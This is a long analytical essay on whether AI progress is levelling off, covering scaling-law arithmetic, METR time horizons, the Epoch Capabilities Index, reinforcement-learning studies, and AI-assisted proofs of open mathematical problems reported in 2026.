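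Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is good and essential for staying in control. He wants people to have enough points in the process where they can understand and intervene, without having to check every task. He and Kapoor argue that societies can choose to keep people accountable through norms, laws and policy, and that liability rules already do much of this. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms toward less human checking. If they are right, human checking will remain the limit only where someone penalizes firms for skipping it.

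## Whether measured ability is levelling off

The prediction that scaling will bring faster data processing and little else requires the models' ability to level off. It also requires people to remain the limit on what AI achieves, which could happen even if models improved forever. Researchers look for signs of levelling off in how well models predict text, how long a task they can complete, and how they score across many benchmarks.

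### What a scaling law predicts

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, or average prediction error. N is the number of parameters in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure what follows "my favourite colour is". A/N^α is the extra error from a limited network, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited text. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

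Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E is 1.69, A is 406.4, B is 410.7, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28. Making the network ten times larger multiplies the network-size term by 10^−0.34, or about 0.46. Training on ten times as much text multiplies the text term by 10^−0.28, or about 0.52. Doing both roughly halves the reducible error (everything above E), but takes about a hundred times as much computing power, because the computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D.

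The table starts from Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their formula.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Computing power | Reducible error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.124 | 1.814 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.062 | 1.752 |

If the first model cost $1 million to train, the third would cost $10 billion at the same prices. Steady gains therefore require resources to multiply at each step. Epoch AI researchers refitted the data in 2024 and got somewhat larger exponents, which would mean slightly larger gains from each hundredfold increase, but the pattern is the same.

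The loss falls by 0.123 in the first step and 0.062 in the second, so the formula predicts a curve that flattens on an ordinary chart. A loss well above the predicted one would be evidence that scaling had stopped working.

### From prediction error to skill

A loss of 1.937 means that the model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 14%. With 10,000 times as much computing power, the loss falls to 1.752 and the probability rises to about 17%. This small gain may understate the improvement in ability, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. A model can lower it by predicting punctuation slightly better or by detecting an error in a proof, and the average doesn't distinguish between the two.

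Small reductions in error can also matter a great deal in long tasks. By the arithmetic in Liang's example of a multi-step agent, halving the chance of a mistake at each step roughly doubles the length of task the agent can handle, so slow, steady improvement in reliability can produce exponential growth in task length.

This also suggests that pretraining alone can't explain recent progress. If mistakes fell only as fast as the reducible error does, each doubling of task length would take a hundred times as much computing power. METR's latest estimate is that task length doubles every 3.6 months, and no developer increases its computing power that fast. Either mistakes on tasks fall much faster than the loss does, or most of the gains come from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better methods, and probably both are true.

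### Returns to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning follows a different curve. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues studied this curve using more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. As they added computing power, scores on problems held back from training rose slowly, then quickly, then approached a ceiling. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it sooner.

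A ceiling of this kind applies to one starting model, one training method and one set of tasks. A developer who reaches it can start again with a better pretrained model or harder tasks. Progress over several years could then consist of many curves that each level off.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before but had involved no very large jumps, despite much more reinforcement learning and several training runs far bigger than GPT-4's. Ryan Greenblatt had previously thought it plausible that models would reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025.

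*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January 2026 data, predicts that the faster pace will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase spending on it tenfold by raising the whole budget by 9%. If it takes half, the same increase requires a budget 5.5 times as large. On this view, developers have had a period of cheap growth that they can't repeat. The argument is good, but the slowdown had not appeared in METR's measurements by November 2026.

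Using more computing power to answer a question also has diminishing returns. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, its charts showed accuracy on competition mathematics rising by a roughly constant amount each time computing power was multiplied by the same factor. If each doubling added five percentage points, going from 50% to 70% would take 16 times as much computing power, and the user would pay for it on every question.

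Longer reasoning doesn't explain all the recent gains, because models have also improved at tasks they must do without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model's time horizon on such tasks was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The new estimate is rough because the test was almost too easy for GPT-6 Astra, but even the bottom of its full range, eight minutes, was well ahead of the forecast. Training on reasoning may still have contributed to this gain indirectly.

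### Data, money and power

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. They expected developers to run out of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

Hoffmann's formula predicts how much a larger network would help if a developer ran out of new text. For the model in the table with 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, making the network ten times larger would lower the reducible error by only about 17%. Even an infinitely large network would lower it by only 31%, because the error due to limited text would remain. Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because the model generates its own attempts, but developers then need many tasks with reliable checks.

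Money is a softer limit. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the largest models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in computing power would take more than five years from higher spending alone. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. Together, the two trends amount to nearly a tenfold increase each year, or a hundredfold increase in about two years. If investment stopped growing but costs kept falling, it would take a little over three years.

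On these assumptions, a funding limit would slow progress considerably but wouldn't stop it. Costs might also fall more slowly, because developers find more efficient methods partly through expensive experiments.

Electricity and chips take longer to supply than money. Epoch AI judged in 2024 that a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest limits. According to the formula, a run that large is enough to cut the reducible error to a quarter, provided there is enough text. None of these limits rules out further improvement this decade, but they make it hard to sustain the recent rate of growth through larger training runs alone.

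### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, because a model's loss doesn't show what it can do. It introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The version it used until November 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, each scored by a program.

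METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can, usually about four attempts per task. It combines the times of the successful attempts with a geometric mean, so that one hour and four hours average to two. Then it runs the AI agent on every task several times and fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person t minutes, the original version of the curve is

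ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the agent's chance of success. Here α reflects how able the agent is, and β is how much harder a task becomes for it when the length doubles. (These are different quantities from the α and β in the scaling law.) At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

An agent with α = 4 and β = 0.5 has a 50% time horizon of 2^8, or 256 minutes. For an 80% chance of success, the log-odds are 1.39 and the task can be only about 37 minutes long. The 50% figure that people usually quote is therefore much longer than the tasks they could safely hand over.

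METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains other ways the time horizon can be misread. It measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. The people METR hires also start without background on the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours, and someone who knew the project might finish it much sooner. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, not the chance on each one. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks near that length it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

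### The trend up to November 2026

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (measured) | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

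METR has changed its tasks and methods over this period, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. It originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, says the time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. The table shows nearly the same rate. The horizon rises from 59 minutes to 40 hours in a year and a half, which is about 5.3 doublings, or one every three and a half months.

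The update also added much harder tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some would take people far longer than any in the earlier set, and some are more open-ended, including judgement tasks on which models did worse than people.

METR needed new tasks because the old set could barely measure the newest models. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that range is about 6.5 times the bottom, which equals nearly ten months of growth at the recent pace. The interval also includes the 12 hours METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, so the measurement alone can't establish that the newer model was better.

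As with Claude Opus 4.6, METR had too few tasks that the model failed, so it had to infer the 50% point from the shape of the curve. In January, METR (2026) had already raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But people had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions, and the lengths of the rest were estimates, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

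With so few hard tasks, small technical choices affect the estimates more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less.

### Equal multiples, unequal steps

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), by the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate from the data how difficulty rises with length.

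They found that difficulty rises steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is not much harder for an AI than one that takes five. So a model whose time horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, though both have improved tenfold on METR's chart. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did, on all 12 measures they used.

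The correction mostly affects older models, with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these, the new estimate falls outside METR's original 95% interval. Models released since early 2025 are above the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

Their result matters more for the future, because nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily with length for tasks that take people weeks. If difficulty flattens out again, a slightly better model could have a time horizon several doublings longer. If difficulty rises more steeply, the time horizon could stall even as models keep improving. METR's chart would then show a sharp jump or a plateau that didn't reflect how the models themselves were changing.

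Other checks suggest that the growth rate is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time.

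An error that differs between short and long tasks would be more serious. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. In that case METR would have underestimated how long the long tasks take a typical professional, and the true growth would be faster than its estimate.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that for most of 2025 the best models had time horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The tasks' topics were public and closely matched skills the labs were already training, such as cybersecurity contests, so a lab could raise its score considerably, even unintentionally, by improving at a few of them. A METR researcher showed in the comments that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the type of curve, but this doesn't resolve the problem with the tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts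 in AI are Wrong*, argues that the tasks models complete inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's trend implies.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI finds that most benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score too high for the test to separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by linking many benchmarks together. Scores from models that have taken both an old test and a new one show how much harder the new one is, so Epoch AI can place an early model and a recent one on the same scale even if they have no test in common.

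For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives a model's expected score at each level of the index. A hypothetical test might have a fairly steep curve and be most informative for models at an index level of 150.

| Index value | Score on the test |
|---|---|
| 130 | 0.2% |
| 140 | 5% |
| 150 | 50% |
| 160 | 95% |
| 170 | 99.8% |

Each row is ten points above the last, but the scores rise by about five percentage points, then 45, then 45, then five. Someone who followed only this test would see a long period of little progress, a sudden leap and then a plateau, even though the models improved at the same rate throughout.

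Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. The best models without this kind of reasoning improved by six points a year.

| Model | Release date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
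| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

The index rose almost 15 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, and at the same rate between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. If scaling had begun to fail in the past year, the second rate should have been lower.

The longer record shows progress speeding up. Epoch AI found in an earlier analysis that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. It dated the change to April 2024, and found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Both roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic since October 2025 would be a further increase, though it was weaker when METR included other developers.

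The 2024 acceleration may not have been general. Epoch AI found it on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, in which models write programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools. Labs have not focused their reinforcement learning on that setup, which would explain the difference. The analysis also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

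### What a plateau would look like

| Measure | Sign of a plateau | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | As computing power grows, the loss stays well above the scaling curve | Leading labs rarely publish their losses, so outsiders can't check |
| Time horizon | Each doubling takes longer than the last | Doubling time of about 3.6 months, shorter than in 2024 or 2025 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Gains fall well below 14 points a year, for longer than the usual gap between releases | About 15 points a year up to June 2026 |

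Neither of the two public measures shows a plateau, so the prediction that ability would level off soon after 2024 was wrong for the skills they cover. Progress from pretraining could still have slowed without showing up in these results, because developers have also used other methods to improve their models.

A short pause in new records is hard to interpret. After Claude Fable 5 set the record on Epoch AI's index in June, no model beat it through the start of August. Claude Opus 5 came closest, at 161.6. But the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and at the usual pace the record would have risen by only about two points in those weeks, so a complete halt would have looked the same as normal progress. By November two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index, though Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,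 found that neither met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

A single benchmark is a worse guide, because a new model can improve greatly by one measure, slightly by another and get worse by a third. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of factual knowledge, GPT-6 Astra guessed 51% of the time when it didn't know the answer, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its accuracy improved only modestly. On long office assignments, it gained about 90 Elo points, which means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, but its work was less well presented.

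Like the S-shaped curve, a test that has become too easy can make ability appear to level off, because the score of a model already at 95% has little room to rise. Some of the questions the model still gets wrong may also have incorrect answer keys, in which case even a perfect model would score below 100%.

Benchmarks can also hide a plateau. When models master a test, researchers replace it with a harder one, and scores start low and rise again. Researchers usually choose tests on which progress seems possible, so the latest benchmark is likely to show fast improvement even if some important skill has stopped improving. If a lab then trains its models on similar questions, scores can rise while the models' other abilities barely change. And when estimates are as uncertain as they were for Claude Mythos Preview, a real halt could go unnoticed for months.

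People also disagree about how fast progress is because they measure it on different scales. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* noted that o3 scored 66% on METR's tasks overall, GPT-5 scored 70%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%. That is a gain of nine percentage points over most of a year, which looks slow. But the same results put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about three times o3's.

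*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no scale for AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer, and that nobody can therefore say whether ability is growing exponentially or levelling off. This is a strong objection to treating a tenfold longer time horizon as tenfold greater intelligence, but a weaker one to the narrower finding that models keep solving problems that earlier ones could not. A complete halt in progress would show up on any scale, as long as the tests still contained problems that the best models fail.

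## Whether models find new ideas or search known ones faster

A model that solves a problem its predecessors couldn't may have found an idea that was new to everyone, or it may have tried known methods in more combinations than any person has time for. Benchmark scores don't show which happened. The open problems that AI systems solved in 2026 are better evidence, because nobody had published the answers and specialists can compare the methods with their own.

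A model could find something new by applying a standard method to a problem where nobody had tried it, connecting methods from distant fields, or inventing a technique that appears nowhere in the literature. "Faster data processing" would be a fair description of models that only applied standard methods, but a poor one of a system that invents techniques. People disagree most about whether it fits a system that connects methods from distant fields.

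Whether a result counts as a new idea also depends on how much the model searched, who chose the problem, and how much people guided the work. One success after a million failures looks more like fast search than one success in three attempts does. Judging which problems are worth solving is part of good research, and a mathematician working with a model may supply the crucial idea. The amount of search is usually the hardest to find out, because labs publish successes much more readily than failures.

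### A new code for Unique Games

In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles made of variables and rules. Each variable can take one of k values, and each rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If a puzzle has a solution that satisfies every rule, a computer can find one quickly. It picks a value for one variable, works out the others from the rules, and tries another value if it reaches a contradiction.

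Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes very hard once a few rules may fail. Specifically, he conjectured that for any small ε > 0, there is some k for which no fast program can reliably distinguish puzzles where at least a share 1 − ε of the rules can hold together from puzzles where at most a share ε can, unless P = NP (meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve).

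The conjecture has consequences for many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, no fast program can guarantee more unless P = NP.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of a conjecture, along with several hundred other results (published counts range from 372 to 706). Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for as long as her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had known her. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the new proofs.

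Proofs in this field usually encode a choice as a long string of bits, so that a few spot checks can reveal an inconsistent string. The standard "long code" records the answer to every yes-or-no question about the choice. A choice among ten values allows 2^10 such questions, so its string has 1,024 bits. Moshkovitz said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, unlike the long code or its shorter variant. The full reaction is on Aaronson's blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*.

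This is the clearest report of a model inventing something among the 2026 cases, and Moshkovitz, who wrote it, knows the codes people had tried. But she wrote it on the night of the release. She also complained that the paper relied on earlier work without explaining how to get around known impossibility results, and she still thought there might be a proof with a more natural code.

Impossibility results could test whether a proof uses new ideas more reliably than a first impression. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, gives the example of P versus NP. Researchers have described one imaginary setting in which P = NP and another in which P ≠ NP, so no method that works equally well in both can settle the question. If results like this ruled out every known technique for some problem, a correct proof would have to contain a new technique.

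Researchers were also making progress without AI. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own amid rumours of an AI proof. Still, Gasarch had thought in January that the conjecture would take another 10 to 20 years to resolve.

### The Riemann hypothesis in two steps

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

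ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. It equals zero at infinitely many points whose real part lies between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that all of these points have real part 1/2. The zeros determine how accurately a simple formula estimates the number of primes up to x. If no zero has a real part above θ, the error is at most roughly x^θ.

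Before October, nobody could rule out zeros arbitrarily close to the edges of that band. One of OpenAI's October results showed that zeros lie at most 3/8 from the central line (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*), so θ is at most 7/8. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. The October result limits the formula's error there to roughly 10^21, and the full hypothesis limits it to roughly 10^12.

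Mathematicians had long expected that proving even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, would require new concepts. AI proved it without them, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The number theorist Alexander Dunn, whose techniques contributed to the proof, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof clearly makes a new connection between known methods. That connection is very valuable because most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker result, according to Maksym Radziwiłł, another number theorist whose work the proof uses.

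On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Mathematicians have barely begun to extract the ideas from the proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) thought on a first look that the proof used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which connects number theory with the mathematics of symmetry. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

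In March, Tao said the problem would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. So far the proof looks more like a connection, but Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, considers it too long and rough for anyone to say yet what new ideas it contains. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, wrote a 265-page working guide with the help of several AI models. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but does not prove any of them. A shorter version of the proof appeared within five days of the announcement.

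### How much Alpöge contributed

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the work took about six weeks. Alpöge's timeline starts with an OpenAI result from 6 October and ends on 16 November. An idea from one company's model therefore helped another company's model, after a mathematician saw how to use it.

In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and then steering the work to the matching situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". He expected other mathematicians to be astonished by how Claude used theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X theta lifts, or 1,000 of them when X is a million. The technique was old, but using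 it so many times may itself be the new idea, so it isn't always easy to separate originality from volume.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of its human guide. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, wrote in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that he could not tell how much of Alpöge's success came from skill at directing AI and how much from better models and more computing power. He first compared the discovery to taking a book off a shelf in a library of every possible book, then agreed with a reader that this understated Alpöge's part.

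Alpöge chose the problem and found the starting point, while Claude did much of the later work in areas where Alpöge says he had little expertise. Claude contributed more than a fast assistant would, but this doesn't show that it would have found the starting point alone.

### Expected routes and distant connections

The proofs differ a lot in how surprising their methods are. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also proved, with heavy use of AI, that the equations of fluid flow can break down without any outside force. Tao found that their strategy followed one of the expected paths. They built an approximate solution numerically, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. Of these proofs, this one best fits the description of AI as a way to carry out known plans faster.

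A result from May is less like a search of known ideas. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart (OpenAI, 2026). He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this with ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, though human mathematicians substantially improved on its result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). The mathematician Timothy Gowers observed that the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought no human should get credit for the solution.

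Ripples can converge on a point and form a sharp peak. The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, is that such peaks can't persist, so waves are much smoother on average over a stretch of time than at the worst single moment. It implies Elias Stein's restriction conjecture, also about waves, which in turn implies the Kakeya conjecture, about needles. A set that contains a needle pointing in every direction can have zero area or volume, but the Kakeya conjecture is that it must still have the full dimension of the space around it. Guth explains how an example that Charles Fefferman found around 1970 led to the connection between this geometric problem and the study of waves.

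People settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only in 2025. OpenAI's October 2026 proof of local smoothing settles it in every dimension. The theorem is much stronger than what people had proved, but a strong theorem can come from one overlooked connection, as the weaker Riemann result did. People had also known for decades that local smoothing was the statement to prove.

In the 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that computing the permanent of an n × n grid of numbers takes far more additions and multiplications than computing a very similar quantity, the determinant. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Anthropic's lower bound grows like exp((log n)^(4/3)) and OpenAI's like exp((log n)^(5/4)), up to constants in the exponents. Both grow faster than any fixed power of n.

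Two labs reached a goal from the 1970s on the same day, which suggests that the best models in general had become able to find the necessary ideas. But OpenAI may have had its proof for some time and released it because of Anthropic's, so the coincidence is only modest evidence.

### Two collaborations with specialists

Ordinary whole numbers split into primes in only one way. This is no longer true if we also allow the square root of −5, because 6 then equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). A class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails in such a number system. In the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each kind of class group occurs. For example, they predicted that in systems built from the square root of a negative number, the size of the class group is divisible by 3 about 44% of the time, which is more than the one third one might guess.

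In December 2026 Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of their conjecture. A team of AI agents did the work, guided by Carlo Pagano, a number theorist who had studied the statistics of class groups for years. Because of his guidance, we can't tell from the theorem alone whether the agents would have found the right approach on their own.

HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of breaking a key. Reducing a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore makes it about 18 billion billion times easier to break. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's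 report.

The model used about $100,000 of computing in 60 hours, a great deal of work in a short time, so speed clearly mattered. But several experts had looked for weaknesses and missed this one, which suggests that the model also looked in a better place. The 60 hours can't be compared directly with the two years, because nobody knows how many hours the reviewers spent on this kind of attack.

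### Which problems fell

If labs try many problems and announce the ones they solve, the successes may be problems that happen to suit AI. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, Noam Brown said it had also tried other major problems without success (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that this explanation is much weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as the warning sign. Forecasters didn't think it was especially easy for AI either, and just before the announcement those on Metaculus still expected a solution around 2035. However, naming one target in advance doesn't show how many attempts on other targets failed.

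### What reinforcement learning adds

Laboratory experiments can show which stage of training gave a model its ability, which the case studies can't. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checking. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, which indicates how reliable the model is when k is 1 and the range of problems it can solve at all when k is in the hundreds.

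On one set of programming problems, training raised a model's success rate on a single attempt from about 24% to 28%. But with 128 attempts per problem, the original model solved about half the problems and the trained one about 43%. Results in mathematics were similar. The table compares the problems that one original model and its trained version could solve on AIME, a difficult school competition, and on a broader set of 500 problems.

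| Solved at least once by | AIME 2024, 1,024 attempts | 500 problems, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 63.3% | 92.4% |
| Only the original model | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Only the trained model | 0% | 1.0% |
| Neither | 23.3% | 3.0% |

Training can make a model more reliable but less versatile. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving one problem on each attempt and a 1% chance of solving another. Training raises the first chance to 60% but cuts the second to zero, because the model no longer uses the unusual approach that the second problem needs. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 3% to 30%. But with 500 attempts at each problem, the original model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

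Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce. But training a model on a stronger model's written solutions enabled it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

Some of the original model's apparent successes may have been luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME however many attempts they allowed. This is a serious problem for Yue and colleagues' mathematics results, although they had checked some of the reasoning by hand. It matters less for their programming results, because a random program has almost no chance of passing good tests.

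Longer training also seems to matter. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the original model failed to solve however often it tried. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the original had been weak, but shrank on some mathematics tests. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) reexamined the trained model and found that it had lost access to more correct solutions than it had gained.

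Yiyou Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming puzzles that it could not solve at all beforehand. At first they gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, since a model that never succeeds gets nothing to learn from. After a long period of almost no progress, the model suddenly learned a working method. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model individual operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on pairs of them. The model learned to combine more than two operations, which it had not practised.

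Together, these experiments suggest that short training on familiar problems mainly makes a model more reliable, while longer training on well-chosen problems can add abilities. They used small models and far less computing power than frontier labs use, so it is hard to say how the balance between these two effects has changed since.

Even if reinforcement learning only made existing steps more reliable, it could still let models solve much harder problems, because errors compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time could in principle write a 1,000-step proof, but it would succeed only about once in 10^46 attempts, far more than anyone could run. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed about 37% of the time.

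### Whether recombination is a limit

Gasarch joked that AI was "merely combining known ideas and writing up the proofs badly", unlike most mathematicians. The joke is that mathematicians also spend much of their time combining known ideas. Every formal proof is a sequence of permitted steps, so in a trivial sense all proofs are recombinations. If "recombination" is defined that broadly, it also describes human proofs and can't explain what models are missing.

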